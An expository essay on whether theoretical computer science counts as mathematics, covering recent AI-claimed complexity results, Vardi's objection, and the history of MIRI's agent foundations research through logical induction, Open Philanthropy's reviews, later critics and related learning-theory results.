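A proof that VP ≠ VNP does not imply that P ≠ NP, though theorists have long regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP. РБК-Украина's *Прорыв после 47 лет поисков* cites Varun Kanade of Oxford, who thinks the methods may bring a solution to P versus NP closer but that it will probably need new ideas as well. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation, "No human mathematician has checked the proof", and describes the main limit of a machine check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in its files, but a person has to check that the paper claims the same statement.

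Strassen's exponent for matrix multiplication, 2.81, had fallen to 2.371177 by August 2026, and in October OpenAI claimed 2.25. The November paper adds that no method can do better, because a faster one would give impossibly small circuits for checking whether lists contain repeated entries. iXBT.com's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the paper allows circuits with division, while the Lean proof leaves division out. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), admits that he had never considered that somebody might prove a lower bound.

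It is too early to treat any of the three as settled. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of its October papers over a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. But the machine checks are a good reason to expect that most of this will hold up. If it does, theorists will have to give up some beliefs they held confidently.

These results would show that computing's problems are deep, but they are poor evidence of what mathematicians think of those problems, since the companies chose them. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports a related concern from an advisory panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up. The panel recommended that companies not give selected experts early access to results, partly because the companies would be borrowing those experts' reputations.

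### Vardi's objection

Moshe Vardi, a theorist at Rice University who specializes in logic and databases, argues in *What Is Theoretical Computer Science?* (2024) that thinking of theoretical computer science as mathematics does harm.

Vardi begins with his own job. Rice's computer science department offered him a post in 1993, and he doubts that its mathematics department would have. Wigderson is one of a handful of theorists whose main appointment is in mathematics. Vardi concludes that if mathematics is what mathematicians do, theoretical computer science isn't part of it. His argument is fair about appointments, where the subject's standing is still low, but it leaves out the congress, the Abel Prize and the mathematicians who use the theorems.

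Vardi's more serious argument is that computing theorists should take physics as their model, because computing matters as a technology that has changed the world. Theoretical physics is full of mathematics, but physicists eventually discard a theory that fails to explain or predict anything. He would apply this standard to whole branches of the subject, not to every paper. He cites von Neumann's warning that a field guided only by aesthetics will develop "along the line of least resistance".

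Vardi's example is satisfiability. Cook's theorem suggests that the problem is intractable, yet over the past thirty years programs for solving it have become so good that industry relies on them. He calls complexity theory the most elegant theory in computer science, but says that it neither predicted this success nor explains it. Knuth made a similar complaint in 1971. Worst-case theory is also misleading about the simplex method, which is usually much faster in practice than its worst case suggests.

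Wigderson had already called the theory of computation "clearly both" mathematics and computer science, and also an independent discipline whose aims go well beyond those of either. His book defines the field as the study of the formal foundations of computer science and technology. Vardi accepts that definition but complains that the book covers much less. He also complains that American theorists narrowed their main conferences in the 1980s, when subjects like databases and program verification moved to their own meetings.

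The two men disagree more about what the subject should reward than about what it is, and the history gives each of them some support. Nobody could have refuted Connes's conjecture by asking which theories predict the behaviour of real computers. But as Quanta Magazine points out, Charles Babbage asked in the nineteenth century how a machine could reach a result fastest, and little came of the question until the 1960s, when people had real computers to try it on. Mathematicians' approval is also a poor substitute for Vardi's test, because they can judge whether a theorem is deep, but somebody else has to find out whether its assumptions fit the machines people build.

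## Agent foundations seeks a mathematical footing for alignment, 2013 to 2018

AI alignment had few theorems in 2013, when a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, decided to prove some. It had begun in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for its first few years its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was its only researcher. It later put most of its effort into public outreach, including an annual conference. In early 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) set out a plan to do less outreach and more mathematics for what it called Friendly AI, meaning an AI that could keep improving itself without losing humane values.

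### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

MIRI classed an open problem of Friendly AI as mathematical if someone had stated it exactly and philosophical if nobody yet knew how to, and it hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* gives causation as the example to follow. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software to do it. MIRI admitted that people often leave something out when they turn philosophy into mathematics.

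*MIRI's Approach* (2015) gave the fullest defence of the method. It explained that MIRI chose problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". One such simplification is unlimited computing power. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had unlimited computing power, by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards from there. *Unbounded analysis* points out that the search is finite, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish it, and nearly half a century passed before a machine beat the world champion. But people had to know about searching a tree of moves before they were ready to write a practical chess program.

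MIRI thought that alignment was still at Poe's stage. Its example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody could write that program for a computer of any size. A program can learn by brute force to get a high score from a sealed box, because it can test every possible program as a hypothesis about the box and needs only the predicted score. But to make diamond, it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles.

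Readers of the post objected that this assumption could direct attention to the wrong problems. One suggested that the difficulty about atoms arises only for a machine powerful enough to use a single true model of the world, whereas a real machine would switch between rough models and need a reliable way to match the concept of carbon across them. Another reader compared machine learning to computer graphics, where the best methods are collections of approximations too complicated to analyse. Nate Soares, who had recently become MIRI's executive director, replied that people could have said the same about the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, before Pearl's work on probability replaced many of their improvised rules.

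MIRI also appealed to history. Turing and Church had worked out a theory of computation before there were computers, and Kolmogorov had put probability on firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. These examples are all successes, so they show that the approach can work but not how often. Another precedent from computing is less convenient for MIRI. In 1948 von Neumann complained that logicians cared only whether a computation was finite, not how many steps it took, and complexity theory grew out of counting those steps.

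Soares and Benja Fallenstein turned the method into a list of problems in MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They later retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which gave the field its name. The agenda's longest part, on "highly reliable agent designs", covers four topics: how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should handle uncertainty about logical facts, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself.

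### What MIRI's staff wanted from academics

MIRI did mathematics partly to solve the problem and partly to attract academic attention. In its 2013 strategy post, it claimed that mathematics "can get academic 'traction' more easily" than forecasting or philosophy. Forecasts about AI depend on assumptions that other researchers may reject, whereas a mathematician can take an interest in a clearly stated problem without thinking it socially important. As evidence, MIRI noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on its first mathematical result within hours of seeing a draft online. A quick comment shows curiosity, but it means much less than a mathematician using the result.

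Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director until 2015, gave the same reason as one of several in an October 2013 conversation, whose transcript MIRI (2014) published. He also wanted to attract the smartest people he could find, and expected to learn things about AI strategy that nobody could learn by armchair reasoning. Yudkowsky's reason was that civilization was not handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". He said he was gathering people to do research, not people who would influence others.

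Some of MIRI's plans aimed at mathematicians. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) mentions possibly advertising in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, but for recruitment. It also reports that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do about it. When Soares took over MIRI, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (as So8res) that the biggest change would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream".

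Yudkowsky came close to rejecting the idea of impressing mathematicians. In an email that Soares (2016) published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Yudkowsky wrote that a hard-looking proof from MIRI marked "a place where we're flailing around". He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to be so simple that a reviewer would think them obvious.

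There is therefore little evidence that MIRI deliberately sought legitimacy. Muehlhauser counted academic interest as an advantage of mathematics, and Soares wanted more academic interest, but neither set out a plan to win mathematicians' respect for alignment as a subject. MIRI cited Turing because his theory had turned out to be useful.

The people MIRI did attract were mostly young. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended its five workshops that year. Nine of them had doctorates in mathematics, and three held faculty posts. The kinds of researchers MIRI most wanted to work with often complained that its work was not formal enough, or was too unclear to follow without more effort than they wanted to make. In a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) also published, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt said that "cultural distance" was perhaps a bigger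 obstacle than the arguments themselves.

### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's first mathematical problem was about an AI that designs its own replacement. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic. Numbers can encode proofs, so "T proves P" is a statement about numbers, written □P. We would like T to prove □P → P for every statement P, since this means only that P is true if T proves it. But by Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only when T already proves P.

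The proof uses a statement S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a statement exists. Suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves S, then T proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. T can also check the proof of S, so it proves □S, and therefore P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □S → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □S → P.
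3. But that is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
4. T can check this proof, so it proves □S. By step 2, it proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, in other words that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore includes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Suppose an agent A acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same T. A cannot predict what B will do, since B will find proofs that A could not. But A knows B's design, so it can prove that if B takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b really is safe, A must infer this from "T proves that b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can justify that inference only for actions that it can already prove safe. A would have to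 find the safety proofs for B's actions in advance, which removes the reason for building B.

A could use a stronger system than B's. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T<sub>2</sub> add the same assumption about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>10</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>9</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>8</sub>. Each generation has a weaker system than the last, so the process stops after ten successors.

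In 2016 a reviewer suggested that this was good enough, because one can choose any finite number of generations. Soares replied that MIRI saw the obstacle as a sign that existing models of reasoning could not handle reasoners that reason about themselves. He said MIRI was not planning to build agents out of arithmetic.

More fundamentally, two of the reviewers expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and probabilities rather than proofs, and people trust themselves fairly well without proving anything. Soares agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the difficulty. But he argued that a rule of thumb that approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either, so it is worth knowing which kinds of self-reference are reliable. His argument is a good reason to study the problem, but it is not evidence that any real system will run into it.

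### Two ways round self-reference

The result that Gowers commented on was an attempt to use probability in this way. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, brought the idea to a four-person workshop in November 2012. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, called it a kind of "loophole" in a theorem by Alfred Tarski. Tarski had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot define truth for its own statements, because the system could then construct a version of "this statement is false".

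Christiano's system assigns a probability to each statement, including statements about its own probabilities. If a statement's probability lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Let G be the statement "the probability of G is less than 1/2". If G's probability were less than 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is G itself. If it were more than 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and G would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so G's probability is exactly 1/2. The paradox disappears because the system never assigns probability 1 to a claim about whether G's probability is below 1/2. Yudkowsky hoped the result would show that Friendly AI was "a productive approach to math qua math" and so interest some mathematician.

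Löb's theorem can also help. At a workshop the next year, Patrick LaVictoire and others studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove in T that the other will. Each program's choice then depends on the other's. Let P be "both cooperate". If T proves P, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate, which makes P true. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves P, so both programs cooperate.

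The idea had academic forerunners, including Moshe Tennenholtz's work on programs that read one another's code. In its review of 2013, MIRI found earlier related work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Muehlhauser took this as a sign that researchers could present the subject in ways "palatable to academia". He also warned that people who worked on these problems only as mathematics tended to produce results with no value for Friendly AI.

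### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe uncertainty about mathematics. If a statement follows from the axioms, the theory assigns it probability 1, even if nobody has proved it. But someone who has calculated the first few million digits of π should think a much later digit is as likely to be 5 as 3.

MIRI had one method that respected logical relations between statements and another that learned from patterns. Soares explains that neither was very interesting alone, and that the simple versions of the two did not fit together. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor published *Logical Induction*, which did both by treating probabilities as market prices.

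Each day the market sets prices between 0 and 1 dollar for statements in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that computes from the prices how many shares to buy or sell. It can go into debt, but on day n it can run only for time polynomial in n.

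The value of a trader's shares depends on which unsettled statements are true. Each day, we consider every way of assigning true or false to statements that is consistent with the proofs found so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, across all days and all these assignments, are bounded but its possible gains are not. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

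Suppose the market always prices a statement and its negation at 40 cents each. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of them is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 20 cents without risk. By repeating this every day, the trader can gain without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the two prices must approach a total of one dollar.

To see how the market learns, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, and let C<sub>n</sub> be the statement that it outputs 0 on input n. Each C<sub>n</sub> can be proved by running the program and recording the steps, but the proof appears long after day n. Suppose the market prices each C<sub>n</sub> at 50 cents until its proof appears. A trader buys a share in one statement, waits for its proof, and only then buys a share in another.

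| Event | Trader's worth if its unsettled share is false | Trader's worth if its unsettled share is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1: buys C<sub>1</sub> | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| Day 4: proof of C<sub>1</sub> appears | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Day 5: buys C<sub>5</sub> | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Day 12: proof of C<sub>5</sub> appears | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Day 13: buys C<sub>13</sub> | $0.50 | $1.50 |

The trader never owes more than 50 cents, and it gains another 50 cents with each proof, so it exploits the market. A similar trader that bought only on days when the price was below 90 cents would gain at least 10 cents each time, so the price of C<sub>n</sub> on day n can be below 90 cents only finitely often. The same is true of 99 cents or any other price below a dollar, so the price of C<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even though the proof of C<sub>n</sub> arrives later.

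Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a program can compute prices that satisfy the criterion, and that several guarantees follow:

- The price of every statement settles down to a limit, which is 1 if the statement is provable, 0 if its negation is, and strictly between them if neither is.
- Given any list of provable statements that an efficient program can write out, the price of the n-th statement on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs take.
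- If no efficient trader can find a pattern in a sequence of statements beyond the fact that a tenth of them are true, their prices approach 10 cents.

The second guarantee has a consequence for self-trust. If T is consistent, then for each n one can prove, by checking all the shorter proofs, that T has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 10<sup>n</sup> symbols. The market's prices for these statements therefore get close to a dollar long before anyone could do the checking. T still cannot prove that it is consistent, and the price of that statement converges to a limit below a dollar.

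Each day the algorithm adds traders from a list of all efficient ones, limits their budgets and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined order cannot make a profit, whichever statements are true. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of anything the combined order buys and lowers the price of anything it sells. The definition requires orders to change continuously with prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a classic result of topology, some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the combined order buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these to keep every trader's total gains limited.

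The algorithm is too slow to run on any but very small problems. The criterion limits the traders to polynomial time, but not the market, and the algorithm finds the market's prices by trying combinations. For 100 statements with prices in whole cents, there are more than 10<sup>200</sup> combinations. MIRI did not intend the algorithm for practical use. When a reviewer complained that one of its forerunners took exponential time, Soares replied that the existing ideal methods of induction could not be computed at all, so a computable one was progress.

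The guarantees also hold only in the long run. If we replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense, the market still satisfies the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited gains from finitely many days. A reviewer of the same forerunner had already objected to guarantees of this kind, wanting to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably now. A safety engineer would need to know that too, and logical induction doesn't guarantee it. But it was an advance as a definition of good reasoning about unproved mathematics, because one natural condition implied many properties that people had previously tried to obtain separately.

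### Where the papers appeared

MIRI's mathematics mostly appeared as preprints and technical reports, or at specialized computer science conferences. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's 2015 paper on making a theorem prover reason about itself appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving. Fallenstein's earlier work on self-trust appeared at a conference on artificial general intelligence. A paper by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on agents that predict one another appeared at the 2016 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. A short version of *Logical Induction* followed at a 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge. Christiano also presented his work on probability and truth to Harvard's logic seminar.

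None of these is a mathematics journal. By the time automata theory was as old as MIRI's programme was in 2018, the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* had published a paper by Elgot. The comparison is a little unfair, because computer scientists now prefer conferences to journals, and Soares said MIRI deliberately chose problems that were "an awkward fit for academia". But choosing such problems made it harder for mathematicians to come across the work.

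MIRI had more influence on lists of problems. In 2015, AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico produced an open letter and a document on research priorities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the document as "drawing heavily on MIRI's work". MIRI may be biased about its own influence, and the document came from AI researchers rather than mathematicians.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

The best evidence of what outsiders thought comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that was considering funding MIRI. Its staff could not judge the research themselves, so in 2016 they organized a review of five recent papers and results that MIRI considered noteworthy. They asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the five were about uncertainty in logic and one about self-reference.

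Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the work was to the risks of advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made. Four technical advisers considered both questions: Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student judged the progress. The advisers and staff then spent a day discussing the results. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reviewed it, based on a presentation.

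The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers mostly did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to safety. They strongly agreed that solving them was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

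The individual reviews were sometimes harsher. One professor liked the general area and wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart, but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another found gaps in the main proof of a paper on learning from delayed feedback, and Taylor posted clarifications. A third thought the same paper added very little to what people already knew. Soares agreed with nearly all of that review, and replied that the paper mattered mainly as a step towards logical induction.

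MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If that is right, the verdict is weak evidence of the work's quality. But it also means that MIRI's results, unlike Karatsuba's multiplication method, could not yet win over qualified strangers without help. The reviewers were computer scientists, so their opinions are only indirect evidence of what mathematicians would have thought.

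Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave it $500,000, the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016). Its reasons for the grant, which had little to do with theorems, were that it was unsure of its own assessment, valued having people in the field who thought differently, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. It also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. He may have understood the work best, but he had also collaborated on it.

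### Dewey's doubts and the second grant

For the 2016 review, Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. In a July 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he thought this kind of theory was unlikely to apply to the AI systems people would eventually build. Few leading AI researchers had taken it up, and he thought training systems to reason as people do was more promising.

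Soares had answered much the same points in his comments on the reviews. He did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic, but he thought a theory of ideal reasoning would help people understand what practical systems were doing, as probability theory already does. He was not surprised that other researchers showed little interest, because MIRI looked for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He agreed that research on existing learning methods was worthwhile, but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI.

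He traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than Open Philanthropy's advisers about aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. No theorem about ideal agents could settle either question. If the advisers were right about both, even excellent mathematics would have made little difference to safety.

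Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support in October 2017, to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the decision largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The unnamed reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety whom others in machine learning considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it planned to fund about half of MIRI's budget.

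## Agent foundations and its critics, 2018 to 2026

In 2017 Dewey doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would ever apply to the AI systems people build. The next year Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, traced doubts like this to a disagreement about what kind of thing reasoning is. He called the view he doubted "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, dates the phrase to September 2018 and notes that people don't even agree on what the dispute is about.

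### Momentum or fitness

Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and with biological fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and prove things about it. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism is likely to leave. Biologists need the concept, but they can't write a short equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and its environment. A realist in Ngo's sense thinks intelligence is more like momentum, so a simple theory could describe it. Ngo thought it was probably more like fitness, because brains and neural networks, the only examples anyone could examine, are messy.

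Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, replied that particular minds are messy, but a theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds and could still be fairly simple. In her analogy, nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory could describe what coastlines a planet can have. She added that people built engines before they had thermodynamics, so success by trial and error does not show that no theory exists.

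One sceptic answered that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices is faster than the textbook one but more complicated, and the even faster methods that followed are more complicated still. Kosoy replied that mathematicians might one day find the best possible speed, or prove that faster methods must keep getting more complicated. Either result would be a theory of matrix multiplication, and she expected something similar for intelligence.

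Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, thought the question mattered much less than Ngo supposed. He was willing to grant that rationality is like fitness, but biologists still needed the theory of evolution, he said, and he wanted a similar theory for agents.

The best reply to Demski was that an imprecise theory helps only with things close to it. Natural selection, for example, explains in a single step of reasoning why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. A search engine rests on many layers of design, from logic gates upwards, and engineers can stack so many only because each layer behaves almost exactly as described. MIRI's theories would have to influence machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AI, and errors would build up along the way. Demski answered that people who secure computers need an argument that rests on a few very likely assumptions,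 not an exact model of every attacker. His critic said that these would have to be assumptions about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory makes them hard even to state.

This exchange is more relevant than the comparison with momentum. Mathematicians can prove theorems about ideal agents whichever side is right, but alignment researchers also need the assumptions of those theorems to be at least roughly true of a trained neural network.

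### MIRI leaves the field

MIRI had already turned most of its effort from agent foundations to a new, engineering-heavy programme, which it pursued from 2017 to 2020. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed". The agent foundations team stayed the same size, though MIRI made no effort to expand it.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Some of its staff had not expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be so impressive, or politicians and the public to take warnings about AI so seriously. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organization had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. One staff member, Lisa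 Thiergart, recorded her dissent. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered refocusing the team, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways.

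These reasons are mostly about time. MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" and did not claim that anyone had refuted it. One reader asked why an organization that wanted to halt AI development would stop funding research that a halt was supposed to make possible. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders had too little hope in the work to keep supporting it themselves, though he personally thought it did more good than harm. This was a serious loss of confidence among the people who had started the research and knew it best.

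In August 2024, Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not yet found funding. Others continued this work outside MIRI. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that had housed research in Kosoy's programme, was spinning that research off and hoped for money from ARIA, a British government research agency.

### Neither mathematics nor science

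After a little over three years of work on agent foundations, Alex Altair tried to explain why outsiders found it so puzzling (*Agent foundations*, 2025). He says that scientists look for a theory that fits what they observe, while mathematicians can study any axioms they like. He is trying to understand something in the real world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he doesn't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as though they had asked why he hasn't "soldered up a prototype". He believes he already has enough information about agents and only needs to understand it.

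Altair's model for agent foundations is the theory of computation, which people developed without experiments. He suggested that Turing had developed it to build better computers. One commenter questioned this, and another correctly pointed out that Turing had been trying to solve Hilbert's decision problem. Altair admitted that he was not confident of his version. The correction weakens his analogy, because Turing answered a question that mathematicians were already asking, and they have not posed a comparable question for agent foundations to answer.

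In a long reply, an anonymous critic accused Altair of choosing a lucky example. Computation turned out to have a simple, exact theory, the critic argued, but most things people understand intuitively do not. People remember the elegant mathematics that became useful and forget the rest. The critic also pointed out that humans and current AI models are at least partly agents, and asked why a theory of agents that explains nothing about either would work for the first really powerful AI. Another commenter, aysja, answered that relativity, information theory and Turing machines all began with armchair reasoning, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that scientists had tested the successful physical theories and thrown out the failures.

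Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory and said that its persistent failure to connect ideal models to real systems made him doubt that the models were relevant. Altair answered that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He acknowledged that he doesn't have one yet and said he would not be surprised if it took a few more years. His reply doesn't address Showell's complaint about the field's past failures.

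Cole Wyeth suggested a possible connection between language models and Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry out the method in full. Wyeth said he had predicted that language models would, without special training, do reasonably well on data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, and that an experiment had since found that they did. He called the connection very loose. Ngo also joined the discussion and said that his views had changed dramatically since 2018 and were now close to the realism he had once doubted.

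### A learner that can ask for help

Kosoy's own programme is a fairer test of Showell's charge, because it has produced theorems that other people could referee. The programme, which she set out in 2018, builds on learning theory, the part of computer science concerned with proving how well programs can learn. The usual measure is regret, which is how much less reward a learner gets than it would have if it had known its environment from the start. A regret bound is a proof that this shortfall stays below a stated amount.

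Most regret bounds assume that every mistake is reversible. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that pays a dollar each time and one that destroys the machine, and nothing indicates which is which. If the machine presses the left button first with probability q, its chance of destruction is q when the left button is the bad one and 1 − q when the right one is. One of these is at least 50 per cent, so no learning method can guarantee low regret in both cases.

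In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy lets the machine hand some decisions to an adviser. The adviser must never fall into a trap and must have at least some fixed chance of choosing the best action. With the two buttons, one delegated press is enough to show which is safe. Kosoy proved that, in general, there is an algorithm whose average regret per step goes to zero as the machine plans over longer periods, even if the environment contains traps and never resets. The machine asks for help only occasionally. She presented the paper at a workshop on safe machine learning at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

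The theorem is about a recognizable safety problem, since a powerful AI could make mistakes that nobody can undo. But its assumptions are far from real systems. It assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and possible environments, and that the true environment is on the machine's list, though no machine could list every way the real world might be.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have tried to remove the last assumption with a theory they call infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole environment. For example, it might be that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, with an opponent free to pick any probability in that range before each toss. The learner aims for the best result it can guarantee against any such opponent. Their *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory,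 the field's main specialist meeting, gives bounds for learners of this kind. It improves on the best known bounds for two existing problems, but does not consider how much computing time the learner would need.

### Why capable agents must model the world

Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what an agent must know, given what it can do. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt proved that, under certain assumptions, intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued the opposite around 1990.

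The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probabilities that govern its environment. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant, as the goals get longer.

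A simple case shows why. Suppose a door opens 30 per cent of the time when the agent pushes it, and we want to infer this number from the agent's choices. We ask the agent to press a red or blue button and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most r times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than r times. Because the agent must choose a button before it starts pushing, its choice reveals which outcome it treats as more likely. A perfect agent presses blue when r is 29 or less and red when r is 30 or more, so the switch at 30 out of 100 gives us the probability. An agent that achieves only half the best possible chance of success still has to switch somewhere between 28 and 32.

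The argument fails for an agent that only pursues goals one step away, because such an agent doesn't need to know the probabilities. In an earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt had reached the related conclusion that an agent that keeps its regret low when many different things change in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Their proof assumes that the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the rest of the environment.

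These theorems partly answer Showell. They apply to any agent that performs well enough, including a neural network that nobody understands. Richens and his colleagues tried their procedure on trained agents in a small simulated environment, and it recovered the probabilities fairly well even when the agents failed at some goals. But nobody has shown that a language model is competent at every goal of the required kind in an environment as open as the internet. The world model may also exist only in the sense that one can calculate it from the agent's behaviour. In that sense, a giant table of what to do for every goal would contain a world model too. An engineer who extracted the world model would learn what the agent predicts, but not what it will try to bring about when nobody gives it a goal.

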